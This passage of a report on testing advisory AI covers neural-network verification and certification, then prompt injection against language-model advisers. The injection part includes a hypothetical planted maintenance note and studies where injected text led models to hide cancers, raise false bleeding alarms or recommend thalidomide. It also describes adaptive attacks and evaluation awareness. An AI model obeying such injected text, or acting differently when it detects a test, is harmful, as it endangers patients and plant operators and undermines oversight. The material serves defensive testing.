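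5. Stop when all the values fit together, which gives a counterexample, or when every case has ended in a contradiction, which gives a proof.

For example, Reluplex can check whether the output of a small network can be 0.5 or more. The network has one input $x$ between 0 and 1, and its output is the sum of two ReLUs, which compute $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$. Reluplex starts with every value at 0 and raises the output to 0.5, which forces the first ReLU's output up to 0.5 as well. That ReLU's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, which makes $x$ 0.5 too. The second ReLU now has an input of −0.5 and an output of 0, as a ReLU should. All the constraints now hold, so the output can be 0.5 when $x=0.5$, and Reluplex found this without splitting the problem into cases.

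Reluplex also narrows the range that each value can take as it runs. If a ReLU's input has to be positive, for instance, the ReLU must be active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs often settled all the others. Checking the head-on property took 52,080 splits across the 42 networks, far fewer than $2^{300}$.

The table gives six of the ten properties they tested.

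| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder head-on: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
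| Intruder far enough away: always "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Ran out of time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row was a real fault. The network's advice differed from the original table's, as simulations had already suggested, and the plan was to retrain the network. Retraining changes the network's parameters, so any earlier proofs about it would have to be run again.

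The 35 counterexamples in the third row turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. A counterexample shows only that the network violates the property, and someone who understands the task has to decide whether the network or the property is wrong.

Katz and colleagues also tested whether one network's advice in five situations could change if every input shifted by up to a limit $\delta$. In one situation, Reluplex took 24 seconds to find a change within 0.05 that altered the advice, and about ten minutes to prove that no change within 0.025 would. In another, the proof took 6 seconds for a limit of 0.01 but four hours for 0.1. The same $\delta$ applied to all five inputs, although they measure distance, angle and speed. An approver would want a separate limit for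 each input, based on how far a faulty sensor or an attacker could shift it.

### The scale of proofs in 2026

Verifiers, the programs that prove such properties, compete each year in VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 properties and found 47 counterexamples, 36 of which match ones that Reluplex found in 2017. They also settled the question about strong turns that Reluplex couldn't answer.

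The best verifiers compute a range of possible values for each layer of the network in turn, and split the problem into cases only when the ranges are too wide to show whether the advice can change. Most run on graphics processors, which can handle many cases at once.

An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. Collins Aerospace contributed larger networks, with up to 262,000 parameters, that estimate how much useful life an aircraft part has left. These estimates are also advisory, since they can help maintenance staff plan repairs or inform pilots in flight. Some of the 62 questions about these networks were whether changes of 5 to 40 percent in a few sensor readings could push the estimate outside its permitted range. Seven verifiers answered all 62.

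Image models are harder to verify. On two networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters that classify 32-by-32-pixel images, the best verifier settled 160 of 200 questions within 100 seconds each. The team that built it had also proposed the questions, after filtering out the easiest ones. The same team shrank vision transformers, a newer type of image model, to fewer than 80,000 parameters because full-size ones are so hard to verify. A hospital's scan tool would probably be harder still if it reads large images and an attacker can change every pixel.

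Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, the fourth-placed verifier gave 94, and the worst gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. Rounding is another source of error. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore can't fully guarantee its results.

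An approver would therefore rather check the proof than trust the program. This matters more now that AI can write verifiers. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and the organisers counted none of its answers as wrong. Some verifiers can output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, but the files are large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents a way to delete unnecessary proof steps. The best version made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller and cut the time to check them by 30 to 88 percent, but the verifier took 7 to 20 percent longer to run. The VNN-COMP organisers want to require checkable proofs eventually.

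### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a statistical method for models too large for a verifier. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position*, a paper on the limits of certificates, that it works with almost any type of model because it changes only the steps before the model's input and after its output.

A scan tool that uses smoothing makes many copies of each scan, adds different random noise to each, and classifies them all. It then gives the most common answer. The noise mostly masks an attacker's small change, so the change can alter only a limited share of the answers. If the most common answer is far enough ahead, no small change to the scan can displace it.

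Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ a lower bound on the probability that the model gives the winning answer for a noisy copy. Then no change smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a share $p$ of the bell curve below. The formula needs $p$ to be above 0.5. Cullen and colleagues give a more general version that also uses an upper bound on the probability of the second most common answer. That probability can be at most $1-p$, and putting this in gives the formula above.

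With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.90$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 1.28 and $R$ is about 0.32. With $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33 and $R$ is about 0.58.

The radius is a Euclidean distance, or $\ell_2$ norm: the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If values range from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a radius of 0.32 can change a single value by almost a third of its range. On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, the attacker can instead change every value by about 0.006, or 1.5/255. The usual attack limit of 8/255 on every value allows a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, so even the radius of 0.58 is well below that.

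Each certificate also has a confidence level, because the tool estimates $p$ from a sample. If 920 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, $p$ is at least about 0.90 with 99 percent confidence. At that level, up to about one certificate in 100 may use a value of $p$ that is too high. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, $R$ can't exceed about 0.65 for this $\sigma$ and this confidence level. More noise gives a larger radius, but it also hides detail that the model needs.

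The certificate applies to the result of the vote, not to the original model. An approver should therefore check that the product takes the vote each time a hospital uses it, since a supplier might skip the vote to avoid running the model a thousand times per scan.

### What certificates cost

Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. VNN-COMP included networks that a researcher had trained specifically to make proofs possible. The table shows three of them, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer. TinyImageNet, like CIFAR-10, is a set of small photographs.

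| Images and limit on each pixel value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

The leading model on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 correctly classifies 93.6 percent of unaltered images and 75.28 percent under attack. The 75.28 percent figure may fall if someone finds a better attack, whereas the certified network's guaranteed 35.49 percent can't, provided that the verifier is correct. But the certified network misclassifies more than 40 percent of unaltered images. If medical images showed a similar trade-off, a hospital would do better with the uncertified model and a careful radiologist, unless it expected attacks on a large share of its scans.

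Widening the first network in the table raised its accuracy on unaltered images to 85.37 percent. However, its certified accuracy fell to 60.28 percent, and the share of images with no answer in time more than doubled.

### Does certification make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certification doesn't yet make a model secure, and may even harm security. Their main point is that a certificate gives a distance within which changes to the input can't alter the answer, but doesn't show that the answer is right. If an attacker alters a scan so that the tool no longer marks a tumour, the altered scan may get its own certificate, guaranteeing that small further changes won't make the tool mark the tumour. They also describe a useless classifier that would always earn a certificate because it gives the same answer to every input.

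Cullen and colleagues raise other objections. Most certificates cover only changes within a set limit, applied to each value or to the whole input, so they are unlikely to cover a rotated image. A company that believes its model is certified may neglect other defences. An attacker who can see the certificates also learns where not to look for adversarial examples, so they would show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

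In approval tests, testers can avoid the main problem because they know the right answer for every test case. They can count only the certificates for correct answers, as certified accuracy does, and the classifier that always gives the same answer would then score badly. The properties that Katz and colleagues proved avoid the problem differently, by specifying which advice is wrong throughout a region of situations.

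A certificate can also be useful while the tool is running, if the attacker's limit is known. Suppose an attacker can change a scan by a distance of at most 0.30, and the tool's answer for the scan it receives is certified to a distance of 0.32. The original scan is within 0.30 of the received one, so the tool would have given it the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, but not because of the attack. Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer stays constant when the attacker keeps within the certified limit. The dispute is therefore largely about whether anyone can know the attacker's limit. Often nobody can, for example when the attacker has broken into a hospital's image archive.

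Users of an advisory component may also misread the certificate. A radiologist who sees "certified" next to "no tumour found" may take it to mean that the answer is correct, and look less carefully. It would be safer to act on missing certificates. Cullen and colleagues consider a missing certificate the only reliable information users currently get from the method, and a scan tool could respond to one by asking the radiologist to read the scan unaided. An attacker could exploit this by causing many such requests, but each one would take up the radiologist's time rather than hide a tumour.

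### Safety nets for neural networks

If a model has few enough inputs, its maker can check every case and store the corrections. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for two simplified, open-source versions of the ACAS X collision advisers, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. In both, a reference table gives the right advice for each point on a grid of situations. The researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table, then ran them on every grid point. A smaller table, the safety net, stores each point where a network was wrong. The system looks in the safety net first and runs the network only if it finds nothing there.

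| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and safety net together | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A full table would need at least 4 GiB of memory, but the newest models of one widely used flight computer have 512 MB. Both systems need to give one answer per second, and on a desktop computer they took less than 0.1 milliseconds per answer.

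Christensen and colleagues published the networks, tables and code, so an approver could repeat the whole check. This would give an exact count of errors, which should be zero, instead of an estimate from a sample. EASA's guidance asks applicants to put a limit on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on those used to develop it. For large networks, statistical theory usually gives limits too loose to be useful. With a safety net, the difference in performance is zero at every grid point, even if the network is poor, because a worse network only makes the safety net larger.

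Christensen and colleagues also count the full check as evidence that the model is stable and robust in adverse conditions, but the check does not establish robustness to attacks. The guarantee applies only at the grid points, and the system treats any real situation as the nearest grid point. In HCAS, neighbouring points are 9 degrees apart in bearing and up to 8,000 feet apart in distance. A small false shift in a measurement can therefore move the system to another grid point, where the table may give different advice.

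But the grid also makes this weakness easy to measure. An approver who knows how far an attacker could shift each input can check whether the advice changes at any grid point within reach. This only requires searching a table, not running a verifier. It wouldn't help against spoofed signals that create a phantom aircraft, because the system would give the right advice for a situation that doesn't exist.

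The real ACAS X systems are much larger than these versions. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, so it can't represent the head-on encounter that Katz and colleagues checked. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a similar grid for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points per network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. They warn against using their sizes to predict those of a certified product. An earlier safety net for ACAS Xu covered whole regions of situations, including the space between grid points, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of $\tau$.

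The method also requires the right answer for every grid point. Collision avoidance has a reference table because engineers can calculate the best manoeuvre in advance. Nobody has such a table for all possible X-rays, so the maker of a scan tool can't build a safety net this way.

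## Testing advisers built on language models

The proofs and safety nets for collision advisers depend on a few numerical inputs and a short list of possible answers. The language model in the chemical plant's control room has neither, because it reads alarms, sensor values and maintenance notes, sometimes with photographs, and replies in ordinary sentences. Testers can still attack it, but they need different attacks and a different way to score the results.

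### Why limits on the size of a change fit poorly

Tests on images usually limit an attacker to changing each pixel by about 3 percent. Text has no equivalent limit, because a small edit can alter the meaning more than a large one. Replacing "open" with "closed" in a valve log reverses the meaning, while rewriting the whole entry can leave it unchanged. Attackers can also add text. For an evaluation in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new language model, the security company Gray Swan chose only places where an outsider could plausibly insert text of any length.

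Many language models also accept images, and PGD, the step-by-step pixel attack, can work on these inputs. But an attacker who can edit the image may find it easier to write words on it.

The model also receives instructions and data through the same channel, because the software around it joins the developer's instructions, the operator's question and the maintenance notes into one text, which the model continues. Developers can mark where a note begins and ends, and train the model to treat everything between the marks only as information. Training makes this behaviour likely but does not guarantee it, so prompt injection can still succeed.

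Finally, a language model doesn't choose its advice from a fixed list. The collision adviser ACAS Xu has five possible outputs, so a tester can easily see whether an attack changed the advice. The control-room model might suggest "reduce the feed" or "lower the feed rate by a fifth", which could be equally good, or "keep running and check the sensor", which could be disastrous. Measuring how much the wording differs wouldn't show which suggestion is dangerous.

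Automated attacks are also weaker against language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write that gradient-based attacks on text are still unreliable, because the attacker has to choose among separate words and a small change of wording can have large, unpredictable effects. One well-known method takes 256,000 queries to optimise a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Skilled people working by trial and error routinely get better results than automated attacks.

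### From a maintenance note to a wrong suggestion

Suppose the pressure in a reactor is rising because a cooling valve has stuck. Weeks earlier, a contractor with access to the maintenance database added an entry that looks like an ordinary calibration record. One passage instructs the model, rather than the maintenance staff, to treat high pressure readings as a sensor fault.

The note has no effect until the pressure alarm sounds. The software then searches the database for entries about the sensor, finds the contractor's note, and adds it to the model's input along with the alarm, the current readings and the operator's question. The model should take instructions only from the developer and the operator, but it also follows the passage in the note. It suggests that the sensor is probably faulty and that the reactor can keep running until a technician has checked the sensor.

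The incorrect suggestion looks like any other, and it may cite the maintenance record as evidence. An operator can catch the error by checking a second pressure gauge, but relying on the suggestion may use up the time needed to cool the reactor.

An attacker could get the same result without giving the model any instruction, for example by falsely stating in the note that the sensor has read too high since its last calibration. A model that ignored every instruction in the notes could still be misled, because it is meant to use them as evidence. Medical Economics (2025) reported that in a study at the New York health system Mount Sinai, chatbots produced false medical information in up to 83 percent of simulated cases when they had no cautionary prompt. One of the researchers said in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that a single misleading phrase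 can lead to a confident but entirely wrong answer. Cautionary prompts reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

A tester should try both hidden instructions and false statements, because software that separates instructions from data may stop hidden instructions but can't detect a false calibration record.

### Cancer images with added text

The best evidence on injected advice comes from medicine. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) tested models that read both text and images. The images came from 18 patients with confirmed cancers that were easy to see. There were three of each type: CT, MRI, ultrasound and endoscopy images, photographs of skin cancers, and microscope images of tissue.

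The researchers asked each model to describe the image. In the attacked versions, they added an instruction to call the organ healthy. They put it in the prompt, in the image itself or in an earlier image, and sometimes made it tiny or nearly the same colour as the background. A licensed physician judged every answer. They ran 594 attacks on four models between June and September 2024.

| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed under attack | Share of otherwise detected cancers that the attack hid |
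|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 86% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two if the attack never helped a model find a cancer. For GPT-4o, it is $(89-22)/(100-22)$, or 86 percent. Clusmann and colleagues instead define the attack success rate as the difference between the two miss rates, which is 67 points for GPT-4o. The usual definition, the share of all attacked cases in which the attack succeeds, would give 89 percent. All three figures are correct, so a test report has to state which definition it uses.

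The researchers also tried simple defences. They reminded the model to behave ethically, had a second copy of the model check the first answer for malicious content, and combined the two. None of these defences worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the reminder cut the share of successful injections from 64.8 to 27.8 percent.

Every image showed a cancer, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. Even without an attack, the models missed between a sixth and two fifths of obvious cancers, which is too many for use as advisers. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the two Claude models and GPT-4o several times, and Reka Core dates from May 2024. The rates therefore don't describe current products, but the experiment is a good template for testing them.

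#### False alarms during surgery

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested attacks in both directions. In February 2026 they gave four models 100 short clips of surgery and endoscopy, with tasks such as spotting bleeding or a needle left inside the patient. The attack was a line of text in the corner of the video that gave a false report rather than an instruction, and resembled a status message from another detection system.

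When the false message stayed on screen throughout, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80 to 50 percent and Qwen 2.5-VL's from 70 to 16 percent. Even a message in only the first of about 750 frames reduced Qwen's accuracy to 39 percent.

The test used ten clips with visible bleeding and ten without, so that missed bleeding and false alarms could be measured separately. A false "no bleeding" message lowered Qwen's accuracy on the clips with bleeding from 100 to 42 percent. A false "bleeding" message lowered its accuracy on the clips without bleeding from 70 to 3 percent, so it raised a false alarm nearly every time. A test that only tried to hide bleeding would have missed this larger weakness.

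Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably protect them from attack. On the bleeding clips, it raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42 to 67 percent but lowered OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 50 to 37 percent. These figures are rough because each condition had ten clips. The newest of the four models dates from June 2025.

### Unsafe advice to patients

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) reports on simulated conversations between patients and chatbots. In each of 12 medical scenarios, the attacker wanted the chatbot to recommend a particular unsuitable treatment, such as red ginseng for high blood pressure, the opioid oxycodone for a headache, or thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. Some prompt injections adapted to the patient's details,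 while others supplied invented research or guidelines.

The researchers ran each scenario three times on each of three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The chatbots gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations (94 percent) with the injection and in 4 of 108 without it. When the patient then asked whether the treatment was safe, the chatbot maintained its recommendation in 75 of the attacked conversations.

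In October 2025 tests of the thalidomide scenario on larger models, the attack worked in five out of five runs on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four out of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results show that the attack was possible, but five runs per model give only a rough idea of its success rate. An attack that works 55 percent of the time would succeed in all five runs about one time in 20. The developers have since released newer generations of all three models.

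The attacker in this study altered the patient's own message, as a malicious browser extension could. This is harder for a chatbot to resist than a false maintenance note inserted by an attacker, because a chatbot is supposed to do what the user's message asks. The 94 percent success rate may therefore overstate how often such notes would work at a plant. No clinician reviewed the advice, and finding out whether one would have rejected it requires experiments with people.

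### What prompt-injection benchmarks score

Most prompt-injection benchmarks test agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. In AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, the model comes across an attacker's hidden instruction while working on an ordinary task. The attack succeeds if the model carries it out, for example by adding a stranger to a company's chat channel.

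*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if it made the model do something harmful and left no clue of this in the model's final answer to the user. About 3 percent of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

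| Test | Cases | What counts as a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | 41 scenarios with tools, code or a computer screen | A harmful action that the final answer doesn't reveal |
| Gray Swan's test in the Beam report | 85 recorded tasks for coding and personal assistants | The model achieves the attacker's assigned goal in a single turn |
| Anthropic's browser test | 110 simulated environments | A program in the environment detects that the injection worked |
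| Zhang and colleagues | 100 surgical clips | A wrong answer to a medical question |

Benchmarks score actions partly because a program can check whether they happened, for example by looking for a stranger in a chat channel. A control-room adviser without tools can't take such actions, so it would get a perfect score on this kind of test even if it told the operator to ignore a real alarm.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, comes closer because some of its tasks involve giving advice, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. But it scores only security breaches, such as stolen data, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems, so a model that recommended a ruinous strategy without causing a breach would pass.

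Work on concealment is more useful for advisers. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) introduces a covert success rate, which counts only injections that work and leave no visible trace in the final response. Concealment depends on whether the model returns to the user's task after the attack. With an adviser, the harm is in the response itself, so a tester would need to check the response for signs that should make the user suspicious, such as a reference to an odd instruction in a note.

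### Scoring wrong, omitted and overconfident advice

To score advice, experts first have to write down what counts as good advice. For the pressure alarm, they might require the model to treat the alarm as real until an independent gauge disproves it. They might forbid any suggestion to continue at full feed but accept several ways of reducing the pressure. They should do this before anyone runs the model, so that a fluent answer doesn't influence the standard.

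Graders can then record these failures separately:

- Wrong advice recommends something on the forbidden list or gets an important fact wrong.
- Omitted advice leaves out a required warning or step, or consists of no answer at all.
- Overconfident advice presents a doubtful conclusion as certain, or doesn't mention a check that the operator could easily make.

Security tests can hide a model's failure to respond. Reco, a company that sells security software, attacked Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them nearly the same safety score. But Fable 5 returned an empty response 61 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for Opus 4.8, which usually explained what was wrong with the injected instruction. An empty response is safe if the attacker wants an agent to send an email, but in a control room it may mean that a planted note has suppressed a warning.

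The way accuracy is calculated can also hide missing answers. Zhang and colleagues left out cases in which a model gave no output, which made up 7 percent of the total for Qwen. Suppose an adviser answers seven of ten alarms, six of them correctly, and returns nothing for the other three. Its accuracy is 86 percent if the tester leaves out the blanks and 60 percent if they count as failures. An obvious blank is less dangerous than false reassurance because the operator knows that there is no advice, which is a good reason to report omissions separately from wrong answers.

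If the adviser states a probability, testers can measure overconfidence with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what turned out to be true:

$$B=(p-y)^2$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability that the sensor is faulty, and $y$ is 1 if it is faulty and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If the sensor works, an adviser that stated 95 percent scores 0.90 and one that stated 60 percent scores 0.36. Most advisers express doubt in words, so graders have to judge whether a sentence such as "this may be a sensor fault, check the second gauge" would prompt an operator to check the gauge.

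Graders should see the advice as the user will see it. Clusmann and colleagues counted an answer as harmless if it reported no disease but included a note that the model had ignored disease as instructed. That is reasonable if a doctor reads the whole answer. But if the hospital's software turned the answer into a green "no findings" label, the note would disappear and the answer would be dangerous.

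To separate the effect of the attack from the model's ordinary mistakes, testers need a clean version of every case:

$$E=\frac{\text{cases with safe advice when clean and harmful advice when attacked}}{\text{cases with safe advice when clean}}$$

If the adviser gives safe advice in 90 of 100 clean cases, and the attack makes the advice harmful in 27 of those 90, then $E$ is 30 percent. The report should also include the ten failures in clean cases, because the operator would receive that bad advice even without an attack.

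#### Who should grade

Expert grading is slow, so many researchers use another language model as the grader. *Will the User Ever Know?* did this to decide whether attacks were covert, and found good agreement with human reviewers, although the humans didn't check every condition. In safety tests, the contaminated note may mislead the grading model too if it reads the note along with the advice. The grader could instead compare the advice with the experts' list without seeing the note.

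The experts also need to know the specific field. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of medical tests, records whether clinicians designed or graded each test and whether their specialty matched the questions. In one study it covers, specialists in obstetrics and gynaecology assessed answers to questions from various fields of medicine. Plant operators could make the same mistake by asking a software engineer whether a suggested cooling rate was safe.

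### Adaptive attacks on published defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

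In each round of these attacks, the attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, and uses the most promising to write the next batch. A person or another language model can do most of this. A defence can therefore block every example in a fixed collection and still fail against an attacker who has had a few rounds to adjust.

One defence against prompt injection marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it. Another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against these defences, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. Repeating the request had little effect when the attacker presented the malicious task as a prerequisite for the user's task.

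Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second. They caution that the figures aren't comparable across all 12 defences, because they tested each defence the way its own paper had. They also gave their attackers large amounts of computing power. A disgruntled contractor at a plant may not have such resources, but copying an attack that someone else has developed can take little effort.

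### Results on current models

Developers now publish the results of injection tests in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 110 simulated browser environments, with ten attempts in each. The safeguards include a check on the model's actions and software that looks for injections.

| Model | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Environments with at least one success, safeguards off | Environments with at least one success, safeguards on |
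|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 1 |

These rates are far lower than those in the medical studies. The models seem much better at resisting injected commands, but the tests also differ. Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and reused them on the newer ones, so this wasn't an adaptive test of Fable 5.1. A contractor who could try out notes on the plant's own model might succeed more often.

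Some of the safeguards also wouldn't work on an adviser. A check on actions can stop a model from sending a file to a stranger, but there is no action to block if the model's only output is a message to the operator that a sensor is faulty.

A model's resistance to prompt injection can depend on where the injected text comes from. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct injections and 97.13 percent of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The failure rate for indirect attacks was therefore 2.87 percent, nearly 300 times the rate for direct attacks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6, showed a similar pattern, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). An adviser that reads maintenance notes or referral letters is exposed to indirect injection, so its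 maker should use the indirect figure.

Results also vary with the setting. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 and since superseded, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a computer through the screen, 78.6 percent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. The ranking of models can also change. Fable 5.1 did worse than Sonnet 5 in the browser test, but in another of Anthropic's tests, 0.07 percent of attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, compared with 2.25 percent against Sonnet 5.

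A model that resists every attack in one test may not do so in a later one. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that no attack on Opus 5 had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The September test used different scenarios, and attacks succeeded in seven of them with the safeguards off.

A request may go to a different model from the one the customer bought. Anthropic's software passes some requests, such as those that seem related to hacking, from Fable 5.1 to older models. Of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in the browser test, 20 worked on the older Opus 4.8 and one on Opus 5. The software might also redirect a plant's questions about control systems, so testers need to record which model produced each answer.

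### A repeatable test for an adviser

A maker could combine the strengths of these studies in the following procedure for the control-room model:

1. Engineers and operators write a fixed set of cases, including real emergencies, false alarms and routine decisions, and an answer key for each.
2. Testers record the exact model version, its settings, the developer's instructions, the documents it can search and the safeguards in use.
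3. They make a clean version of each case and several attacked versions, with attacks that suppress a warning, raise a false one or change a recommendation. Some contain hidden instructions and others only false statements.
4. They run every version several times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.
5. A separate team that knows the defences spends a fixed amount of time and money on adaptive attacks.
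6. Experts grade the answers without knowing which came from attacked cases, and the testers report wrong, omitted and overconfident advice for each attack goal.
7. The maker repeats the test after each update to the model, the instructions, the document search or the safeguards.

The fixed cases let testers compare versions, but the attacks in them go out of date. If an update stops last year's attacks, the developer may have improved the model's general resistance or only trained it to recognise those examples. The adaptive team helps testers tell which happened. Testers should also keep some cases secret from the developer. Anthropic similarly keeps its browser environments out of training.

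Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of injection attacks may contain the same attack many times over, and reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. A thousand rewordings of one false calibration record, for example, would test a single weakness. It would be better to vary the source of the text, the goal of the attack and the method of persuasion.

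Reusing recorded cases can also distort comparisons between models. Gray Swan replayed each recorded task on the new model from the point where the injection appeared, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that a different model may then behave unexpectedly. The attacking system had also trained against Claude models, so it is an uneven test of other models. A plant choosing between two suppliers should give the attackers equal time to adapt to each supplier's model.

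The test cases should also look real. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of Anthropic's testing, notes that in 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a choice. It isn't clear how much its behaviour changed, or in which direction. But a model that recognises an artificial alarm may be more suspicious of the notes than it would be in the plant. Testers can use old alarm logs and genuine maintenance records, and insert the attack in the same format.

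Expert time will probably limit the size of the test. A test with 40 cases, one clean and four attacked versions of each case, and five runs of each version produces 1,000 answers. If two experts each spend two minutes on every answer, grading takes about 67 hours of their combined time. A program could pick out blank answers and exact repeats, which would leave the experts more time for the answers that sound plausible.

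The maker would have to do this often. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, about two months after the September results. A plant that can't test that often could keep a fixed version for as long as the supplier offers it and run the full test before switching.

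## Testing whether people follow manipulated advice

Tests on the model show how often an attack produces bad advice. Testers have to run experiments with people to find out how often a radiologist, operator or pilot then acts on that advice.

### Reliance on right and wrong advice

Testers need one reliance rate for right advice and another for wrong advice:

$$r=\frac{\text{right advice followed}}{\text{right advice given}},\qquad w=\frac{\text{wrong advice followed}}{\text{wrong advice given}}$$

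A perfect user would have $r=1$ and $w=0$. A user can be accurate overall and still have a high $w$. Suppose a tool is right in 95 of 100 cases and an operator always follows it. The operator's accuracy is 95 percent, which may be higher than anyone achieves alone, but $w$ is 1, so anyone who controls the tool's advice also controls the operator's decisions. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) therefore stresses reporting both accuracy and reliance.

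People can agree with advice without following it. If a tool labels a scan healthy and a radiologist agrees, the radiologist might have reached the same conclusion without the tool. Testers can distinguish agreeing from following by asking for an answer before showing the advice.

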